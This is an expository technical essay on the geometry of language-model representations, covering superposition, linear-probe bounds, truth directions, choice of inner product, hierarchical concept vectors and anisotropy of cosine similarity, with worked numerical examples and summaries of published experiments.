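*Toy Models of Superposition* showed this in very small networks trained to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only two features if all five were usually active. If each was rarely active, the network kept all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

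The price of superposition is interference, the error that other active features add to a reading. Suppose each feature has a random vector of length 1, which also serves as its probe. If k other features are active at strength 1, the reading of feature i is

a_i · h = z_i + (the sum of k dot products between a_i and the other active features' vectors).

When k features with random directions are active in d dimensions, each typically contributes interference of about 1/√d. The variances of these contributions add up to k/d, so the typical total interference is √(k/d), or about 0.07 for ten active features in 2,048 dimensions.

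An error of 0.07 is small if features are either absent (0) or present (1) and the cut-off is 0.5. An absent feature would cross the cut-off less than once in a trillion readings. With 100 active features, the typical interference rises to 0.22, and about 1.2% of absent features would appear to be present. A network with a million features would have about 12,000 false positives on every input. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

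### How many features can fit

The √(k/d) formula describes typical inputs. Garg and colleagues set a stricter standard: every feature's reading must be accurate to within a fixed error ε on every possible input with at most k active features. Strengths can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. They prove that a number of dimensions of order

k² × log m

is enough for linear probes to read m features, and that nearly this many are necessary. The lower bound is of order (k² / log k) × log(m/k). In both bounds, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays fixed.

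The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors. If every pair of feature vectors has a dot product below ε/k in size, then k active features can't add more than ε to any reading. For random vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√d, the chance that one pair breaks this limit is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k²). As in the proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, adding up over all pairs shows that the chance of any failure is less than

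m² × e^(−dε²/2k²).

This is below 1 once d exceeds 4k² ln(m)/ε², so a suitable set of vectors must exist.

For a million features, ten of them active, and an error of at most 0.5, this formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. The earlier calculation gave almost no false alarms in 2,048 dimensions with the same number of active features. The formula gives a larger number because its guarantee has to cover the worst possible input. Among a million random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the ten that interfere most with a given probe each add about 0.1 to its reading. If those ten features were active together, an absent feature would appear to be fully present. A typical input doesn't contain a combination close to this one, although real features don't become active at random.

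The lower bound is harder to prove, because the probes may differ from the feature vectors. The argument runs as follows:

1. Make a table with m rows and m columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of probe i with feature vector j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since all the vectors have d coordinates, the table has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are independent.
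2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
3. Draw a graph that joins each such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many edges a graph must have, implies that there are a great many pairs. Some probe must then suffer interference above ε/k from at least 2k features.
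4. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction. An input with just those k features active produces an error above ε, which breaks the requirement.

Without the restriction to linear probes, far fewer dimensions are enough. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from a few measurements, show that the number required is of order k × log(m/k). Of all the lists of strengths that reproduce the activation exactly, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. For k = 10 and a million features, ignoring constant factors, k × log(m/k) is about 115 and k² × log m is about 1,380. So a network may store features in an additive code that no set of linear probes can read accurately.

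Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't close this gap. The ReLU preserves the order of the readings, so it can't separate inputs that the linear reading mixes up. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to probes that only have to detect whether a feature is present.

### Feature vectors don't have to be perpendicular

Unrelated features don't need nearly perpendicular vectors, contrary to a common belief. Garg and colleagues show this with a simple construction. They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors that serve as both feature vectors and probes. They then add three times one extra unit vector to every feature vector, and three times another to every probe. The two extra vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the rest. Any two feature vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature vector has a cosine of only about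 0.1 with its own probe. With enough dimensions, the probes still read every feature accurately, because the additions barely change the dot products between probes and feature vectors.

Each feature's vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes. The feature vectors can overlap heavily if the probes compensate, but the vectors then have to be longer. If all feature vectors and probes have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's vector must nearly coincide with its own probe, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular to each other.

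Features with related meanings overlap in real models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each by averaging the displacements between the two words in ten pairs of antonyms. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, three directions captured more than 45% of the variance across the axes; they would have captured about 9% if the axes had been perpendicular. The cosines between axes closely matched the correlations between people's ratings of words on the same scales.

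The overlap also affected steering. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word along one axis, the model's ratings of that word on other axes changed roughly in proportion to the cosines between the axes. But these axes are displacements between groups of words, and the words listed as "beautiful" may also be pleasant, so some of the overlap could come from the word lists rather than from how the model stores each feature.

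Testing for an additive code is harder because nobody has a list of the true features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, looked for features that sparse autoencoders find repeatedly. Their theory predicts that if an additive code with sparse strengths exists, autoencoders with larger dictionaries should keep the most common features and add rarer ones.

One study trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 dictionary vectors on the outputs of two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of autoencoders trained on different texts, compared with at most 15%, and mostly 0%, for a baseline that used principal components. The repeated features are evidence for shared structure, but because about 30%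 did not match across all the larger dictionaries, it is still unclear how much of the activation an additive code explains.

### The case of truth

Truth is one of the most thoroughly tested candidates for a linear feature. Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Separate sets covered city locations, number comparisons and translations of Spanish words, and some sets had negated versions. They first swapped activations between prompts to find which ones affected the model's judgement of a statement, then trained probes on the residual stream at the end-of-sentence punctuation mark.

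The main test was whether a probe would work on a subject it wasn't trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translation.

The probes might instead detect how probable a text is. True text is often more probable than false text, but negation can reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict.

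Another explanation is that the wording alone reveals the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) trained classifiers on fragments of the text, without a model's activations. They reached 97–99% accuracy within the number comparisons, so a high probe score there is weak evidence. But a text classifier trained on the number comparisons got only 49% of the translations right, compared with 97% for the probes. The transfer result is therefore much stronger evidence than the accuracy within a single set.

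The same check gives different results for two ways of labelling the stones in OthelloGPT, the board-game model. When stones were labelled black or white, a classifier that used which player had placed each stone, but ignored later flips, reached 80% accuracy, more than the linear probe's 74%. When they were labelled "my" or "your", the probe reached 99% and the classifier 81%.

Marks and Tegmark also added their vectors to the activations of false statements, and subtracted them from those of true ones, to see whether this would change the model's labels. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled the false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally has for true ones, or the reverse. All the tests used translation statements.

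| Training text and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

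The truth probes had very similar accuracy on these statements, but the difference-in-means vectors had much larger effects in the smaller model. Part of this gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same output from its own probe as the average activation for true statements. With this scaling, the logistic regression vector is the projection of the difference in means onto the probe direction, so it is shorter than the difference in means unless the two point the same way.

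The strong effect of the probability vectors is a bigger problem for the interpretation. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements, so this test can't separate them well. The intervention shows that the vectors affect the verdict, but the case that they represent truth depends more on the transfer results. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that even those results can't distinguish truth from closely related features such as "commonly believed".

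### How far the truth direction transfers

Later experiments found clear limits. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on city locations scored close to 1 on new statements of the same kind but close to 0 on negated ones, because it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

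A probe that detects a close association between "Paris" and "France" would behave like this, because the association makes both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" look true. By the middle layers, the city probe also worked on negations, so a test at a single layer could have supported either conclusion.

Harder statements caused more lasting failures. One set of statements gave the number of cities in a list that belong to a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. A linear probe could therefore find at least some of the information in the longer lists, but along a different direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the best probe nearly perpendicular to the best probe for the statement alone.

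Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these generally worked on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that training on a single kind had not found.

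The cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one scored on the other's data. A version that weights directions more heavily when the activations vary a lot along them explained 98%. Low cosines between truth probes are therefore poor evidence that a model has separate representations of truth.

Ying and colleagues then steered an 8-billion-parameter model on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, by 0.05 in log-probability on average. The shared direction reduced that preference by 0.07, although it detected truth well across many kinds of statement. It also reflected whether the model was agreeing with the user, which has little to do with factual questions.

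## Angles depend on the choice of inner product

The two kinds of cosine that Ying and colleagues computed between truth probes differed because they used different inner products. An inner product is a rule that multiplies two vectors to give one number, and the angle between two vectors is undefined without an inner product.

### Stretching a right angle

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, since 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is then 4 − 1 = 3 and both have length √5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the angle is 53 degrees. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 instead would reduce the angle to 11 degrees. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would stay perpendicular in both cases, because each lies along a coordinate axis.

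We can get the same result by leaving the vectors alone and changing the rule. A general inner product has the form

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀMw,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive squared length. The dot product is the case in which M is the identity matrix. If M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inner product of the two original vectors is 4×1×1 + 1×1×(−1) = 3, and their cosine is again 0.6.

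For any d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, some M makes them all perpendicular to one another. If G is the matrix with those vectors as its columns, one such M is (GGᵀ)⁻¹. Finding an inner product that makes a few dozen concepts perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions is therefore unremarkable, unless something other than those concepts determines M.

### The output probabilities fit many inner products

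A model's predictions don't determine which inner product to use. A token's logit is h · u, where h is the final activation and u is the token's output vector. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, the two changes cancel, as they did for displacements and probes, and every logit stays the same. Adding one constant vector to all the output vectors doesn't affect the predictions either, because it changes every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities the same.

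For example, let h = (1, 2), and let two tokens have the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The logits are 3 and −1. If we double the first coordinate of the output vectors and halve that of h, the logits are 0.5×2 + 2×1 = 3 and 0.5×2 − 2×1 = −1. The probabilities stay the same, but the angle between the output vectors falls from 90 degrees to about 53.

Some of this freedom exists in the weights of real models. If a model doesn't also use its output vectors as input embeddings, we can halve one of the gains in its last normalisation layer and double the matching coordinate of every output vector. This changes the angles between the output vectors but leaves the model's outputs the same.

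Training on next-token prediction depends on the output vectors only through the predicted probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines between these vectors to reflect meaning.

### An inner product based on concepts

Their alternative starts with causally separable concepts, meaning concepts whose values can occur in any combination. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English → French and English → Russian are not, because no word can switch to both languages at once.

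Each concept has two vectors. One is the difference between the output vectors of paired words, such as "queen" minus "king". Its dot product with the final activation gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", so it works as a probe. The other is the difference between final activations for texts that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". It works as a steering vector, so adding it should raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". Its dot product must therefore be positive with the gender probe and zero with the probe of every separable concept, such as language.

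A causal inner product is one that makes the probes of all separable concepts perpendicular:

v_genderᵀ M v_language = 0.

The vector M v_gender then has a dot product of zero with the language probe and a positive dot product with the gender probe, as the gender steering vector must. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction meets all the requirements. Multiplying a probe by M therefore turns it into a steering vector.

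The cat and happy vectors can illustrate this if (1, 0) is the gender probe and (0.6, 0.8) is the language probe. The probes are perpendicular under the inner product defined by the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying the gender probe by this matrix gives (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to an activation raises the gender reading by 1 and changes the language reading by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Adding the gender probe itself would also raise the language reading by 0.6.

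In a real model, finding M this way would take thousands of known concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, that gives almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, they prove that the covariance matrix of the output vectors determines M except for d free numbers, one for the scale of each concept direction. They have no principle for choosing these numbers and take the simplest option:

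M = Cov(u)⁻¹.

This is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then using the ordinary dot product. Whitening subtracts the mean and changes coordinates so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

The resulting angles no longer depend on A. Multiplying the output vectors by A turns their covariance matrix into A Cov(u) Aᵀ, and A cancels out of the inner product. But the angles now depend on the vocabulary. The covariance counts a rare word fragment as much as the word "the", and a different weighting would give different angles.

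### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capital letters and pairs of languages, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned much better with the average difference for the other pairs than the differences between random word pairs did. The exception was thing → part, as in "bus" and "seats".

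Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the whitened inner product, but related ones, such as the verb endings, were not. Some of that contrast would appear even if the output vectors were random. The differences for "accept" → "accepts" and "accept" → "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept", so they would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three words had random, perpendicular vectors of equal length.

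The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in Llama 2, which surprised Park and colleagues. It failed most clearly on the frequent → infrequent concept, which overlapped with many separable concepts until the researchers whitened the vectors. In Gemma-2B, only the whitened dot product still reflected the concepts' meanings.

To test the link with steering, they took 15 prompts that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the", and added the gender probe multiplied by Cov(u)⁻¹. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. With a large enough multiple, "queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the". But adding a vector s to the final activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by s · (u₁ − u₂), whatever the prompt, so the 15 prompts aren't 15 independent tests.

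The method covers only the last layer and concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. It isn't clear which pairs would define truthfulness, for instance. One pair can also fit several concepts, since "king" and "queen" differ in first letter as well as gender.

### Hierarchies and categories

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to these concepts, defining each by a set of words. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" if every mammal word is also an animal word.

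Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, or cats over dogs. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, because otherwise some of them would gain on others. Words for other things must also share a single value, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero. This fixes a natural length for the vector, namely the length of an animal word's projection onto it. The theory makes two predictions in whitened coordinates:

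- The animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, and also to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors.
- The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the model can vary the probabilities of the categories freely, the polytope is a simplex, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four.

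The tests used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and covered 593 noun and 364 verb concepts in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The held-out words landed close to the predicted value, and random words landed close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words landed near zero too. The main noun results were similar in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

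They also measured how adding a concept vector of length 1 changes the logit difference between two words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words from the two categories.

| Vector added | Effect on that contrast | Effect on a subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
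| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The subordinate effects average close to zero, but individual word pairs vary. A change of 1.22 in the logit difference multiplies the odds between two words by more than three. A random direction would have a similar effect, because whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so adding any vector of length 1 typically changes the logit difference between two random tokens by about √2 ≈ 1.41. The evidence that the model has these directions therefore comes from the large effects in the middle column.

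### The same patterns in nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and polytopes would appear in almost any high-dimensional data. They ran the original code for Gemma-2B on words for emotions, and the plot for joy and sadness looked just like the perpendicular animal plots, though one might expect opposite emotions to have vectors pointing in opposite directions. They also got right angles and simplices from five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated things each, and from the animal categories after replacing Gemma's output vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model.

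A six-token example shows how hierarchies can produce right angles automatically. Suppose the tokens a to f have perpendicular output vectors of length 1 after whitening, which is possible in six dimensions. (Subtracting the mean first would make all their cosines −0.2, but the results below would still hold.) Now invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c. Within it, a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

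blegg · lant = 1/3,

blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

It follows that blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, the same relation that the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal". Similarly, blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Golechha and colleagues define the blegg vector as the sum of its tokens' vectors. The sum satisfies the second relation but not the first. With the average, both hold for any grouping of the tokens.

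Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the output vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the same relations still hold approximately for invented categories.

Three random points form a triangle, because the chance that the third falls exactly on the line through the other two is zero. Similarly, four random points form a tetrahedron. A new random point will almost never fall inside a polytope with fewer corners than the space has dimensions, because such a polytope is flat in at least one direction and has no volume. For points spread evenly through a ball in 2,048 dimensions, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi implies that about 2^1024 / 2,048 points, or roughly 10^305, are needed before a new one is likely to fall inside the shape they span.

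Nonsense categories can also form tidy clusters at the corners. A random whitened word vector in 2,048 dimensions has length 45, and the average of 100 of them has length 4.5. Each of the 100 vectors contributes to that average, so its projection onto the average is also about 4.5, give or take 1. The vector of a new word that wasn't included in the average would have a projection of about 0.

### What the later controls show

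One of the paper's authors replied in an online discussion that the plot for joy and sadness didn't use an estimate of the joy vector, so it couldn't show the angle between them. When both vectors were estimated from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22. In 2,048 dimensions, this is about ten standard deviations above zero, so the vectors are not perpendicular. A positive cosine makes sense if the vectors share an "emotion" part and the opposition between joy and sadness is in their difference.

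The reply also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines. The published version has several, and they differ in how much they prove:

- With a randomly chosen concept in place of the true parent, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was far from zero. But two unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71 in this test. The result shows only that chance near-perpendicularity can't explain the pattern.
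- With shuffled output vectors, the cosine was still close to zero. This agrees with the six-token example. The right angle appears because the child's words are a subset of the parent's.
- Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real output vectors but moved away from zero, to around −0.2, for the shuffled ones.

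We can reproduce that last number with averages of perpendicular random vectors. When a child category is half the size of its parent, the expected cosine is about −0.24. Part of each average is then noise from the particular words sampled, and the two samples no longer share enough of that noise for the terms to cancel. Real categories pass the test because their words have a common component that any large sample will contain.

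This is stronger evidence that the categories have stable vectors than that hierarchies have a special geometry. If a parent category consists of several non-overlapping children, and each category's vector is the average of its word vectors, then for any data the dot products between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vectors average exactly zero, weighted by the children's sizes. Park and colleagues used a different estimator that behaves similarly, so the informative finding is that the individual cosines, and not just their average, were close to zero with whitening but not without it.

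Given this objection, right angles and simplices alone are not evidence for the theory. But the objection doesn't explain why new words fall where the theory predicts, or why sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors in Gemma but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling.

### Which quantities survive a change of coordinates

Disputes like this are easier to settle if researchers list the changes of coordinates that would leave a claim true. Yao and colleagues checked common measurements in this way. Each quantity in the table stays the same under the changes in its own row and in the rows below it.

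| Change of coordinates | Quantities that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | The number of independent directions in centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; canonical correlations, which compare the best-matching linear readouts of two sets of activations |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Cosines between directions; leading principal components; participation ratio; intrinsic dimension; nearest neighbours |
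| Rotation only | Norms and distances; the length of a steering vector; a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error |

The participation ratio shows the difference between the first two rows. For two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, the ratio is 5² / (16 + 1) ≈ 1.47. Tripling both coordinates leaves it unchanged, but doubling only the second makes the variances equal and raises it to 2.

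SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, computes canonical correlations, which stay the same under any invertible linear map. But it first discards directions with little variance. Rescaling the coordinates can change which directions it discards, and therefore the result.

Any invertible map also preserves regions that depend only on probe readings, provided the probes change to match. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes concepts with such regions. "Bird", for instance, could be the region where the readings for "has feathers" and "lays eggs" both exceed a threshold. Xiong estimates the attribute directions in the space defined by the causal inner product, but checking whether a point lies in a region doesn't require measuring any angles.

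### Attention keys

The choice of coordinates matters most inside an attention layer, where the score depends on a query q and a key k only through their dot product. If we multiply the matrix that produces the queries by an invertible matrix A, and the matrix that produces the keys by the inverse transpose of A, the queries and keys change but the scores stay the same.

The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and their scores with the query (3, 1) are 4 and 2. Doubling the first coordinate of each key and halving that of the query gives the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the query (1.5, 1). The scores are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the keys is now 0.6. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input even though the cosine similarities between their keys differ.

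Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The two coordinates in a pair must then stretch by the same factor, but different pairs can still stretch by different factors, so the cosines can still change.

This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Applied to two models with identical outputs, it could delete different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest a distance that avoids the problem:

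d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries of (q · (k₁ − k₂))².

This is the average squared change in the attention score from replacing one key with the other. Stretching the keys and queries in opposite ways leaves it unchanged.

None of this affects cosines in the residual stream, because the change in the query and key matrices doesn't alter the stream at all.

A good reply to this line of argument is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in that model are facts about it, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that these facts are then about the weights and the training procedure. The same geometry should appear in other training runs before anyone generalises from it.

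Jiang and colleagues show in a simplified setting that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Training may therefore make ordinary angles meaningful, which would fit the results for Llama 2. But the ordinary dot product fails in Gemma-2B, so it needs to be checked for each model.

### Measuring distance by the output

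Another option is to give up on activation coordinates and measure how far apart the model's predictions are. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the Fisher–Rao distance. For two next-token distributions p and q, it is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(p_a q_a) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens a. The square roots of the probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the distance is twice the angle between two such vectors. With two possible tokens, moving from probabilities of 50% and 50% to 60% and 40% covers a distance of 0.20. Moving from 99% and 1% to 89% and 11% covers 0.48, although it also shifts ten percentage points.

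This distance is much less arbitrary than the choice of M. Chentsov proved that, apart from its overall scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information, such as splitting one outcome into two by a coin toss.

It also gives a length to small changes in an activation. If δ is a small change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed, is approximately

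½ δᵀGδ.

At the last layer, G is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each token weighted by its probability in the current context. At earlier layers, G also includes the effect of the layers between that layer and the output. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000.

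G is related to the causal inner product. Whitening the output vectors requires the opposite change to the final activations, which gives them the inner product hᵀ Cov(u) h′. If every token were equally likely, G would equal Cov(u). The main difference is that G gives more weight to tokens with higher predicted probability.

Picozzi also compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers. For each model, he ranked pairs of text passages by the distance between their next-token distributions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, against 0.62 for cosine distances between middle-layer activations. All the models learned to predict text, so their predictions should be similar. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that the models work in similar ways internally.

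The Fisher–Rao approach has its own drawbacks. The matrix G differs from prompt to prompt and is accurate only for small changes. It also assigns zero length to any change that doesn't affect the next token, even if the change would affect later tokens.

Many uses of G require its inverse, which doesn't exist if some directions have zero length. Picozzi therefore adds a small multiple of a reference matrix R to G before inverting. The results don't depend on the choice of coordinates if R changes along with them, but someone still has to choose R. The experiments use the identity matrix in the model's own coordinates, which is the ordinary dot product.

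## Distances and nearest neighbours among real activations

One way to guess what an activation represents is to look up its nearest neighbours among activations from known inputs. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) did this for models that combine images with text. The researchers ran 2.99 million image captions through a language model and stored every token's activation at eight layers. For each image patch, they retrieved the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's activation. For one patch showing a building, they retrieved the word "stories" from a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 models, a GPT-5 judge found a fitting word among the top five matches for 68% of patches, compared with 32% when the matches came from the embedding table.

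Neighbours can therefore be informative, but a search returns the closest stored vectors even when none of them is related to the query. A high similarity score doesn't rule this out, because unrelated activations can also score above 0.9.

### A shared offset raises every cosine

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of random pairs of activations. It is close to 0 if the activations spread evenly over all directions, but is often much higher. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2, representing each sentence by the mean of its token vectors. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999, an angle of less than one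 degree, for Mamba-130M, which isn't a transformer.

These figures depend on the setup as well as the model. For averaged token vectors from BERT, an early language model, *Lost in State Space* quotes about 0.99, while Parupudi measured 0.55.

Such values can come from a shared offset, since the cosine of two otherwise unrelated activations equals the offset's share of their squared length. With m for the average activation and r for what remains, this share is

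‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖r‖²).

Adler, Byers and Crovella measured both lengths in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). They averaged the activations of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens over many contexts, then compared these averages with their common centre. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to their measurements.

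| Model and layer | Length of the offset | Average distance from the centre | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, after block 6 | 54 | 44 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, after block 12 | 379 | 115 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B, embeddings | 26 | 78 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, after block 26 | 424 | 281 | 0.70 |

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a second measure, the norm of the average activation divided by the average norm. If all the vectors have length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the square of this ratio, because averaging the dot products u_i · u_j gives the dot product of the average vector with itself. The average cosine therefore measures how far the cloud of activations lies from the origin and is a poor measure of its shape. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) pairs average cosine with IsoScore, which measures how evenly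 the data are spread across all the dimensions and doesn't change when the whole cloud shifts.

Researchers still disagree about what causes anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed causes, including the training signal from rare tokens and self-attention. Godey and colleagues found anisotropy in models that read and predict characters or bytes, so rare tokens can't be the only cause. They also passed random inputs through an untrained transformer block and found that the average cosine similarity was slightly higher between the outputs than between the inputs, so some of the effect appears before any training.

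### One coordinate can dominate

The offset may lie almost entirely along one coordinate. For example, two unrelated vectors with 768 coordinates, each 1 or −1, have a squared length of 768. A typical dot product between them is about √768 ≈ 28 in size, so a positive one gives a cosine of about 0.04. Two related vectors of the same kind that agree in three quarters of their coordinates have a dot product of 576 − 192 = 384 and a cosine of 0.5. Giving all four vectors an extra coordinate with the same value c adds c² to every dot product and every squared length.

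| Value of the extra coordinate | Cosine, unrelated pair | Cosine, related pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

The related pair still has the higher cosine, but the difference shrinks from 0.46 to 0.004. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the same argument to explain why certain outlier tokens from different images point in almost the same direction.

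If the original vectors a and b differ in length, the extra coordinate can also change the ranking. For large c, the cosine is approximately

1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2c²),

so it ranks neighbours by Euclidean distance. An analyst who chose cosine in order to ignore length would no longer be ignoring it.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that a single coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between activations in real models, and called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformer language models with 768 coordinates per layer. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of the average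 cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

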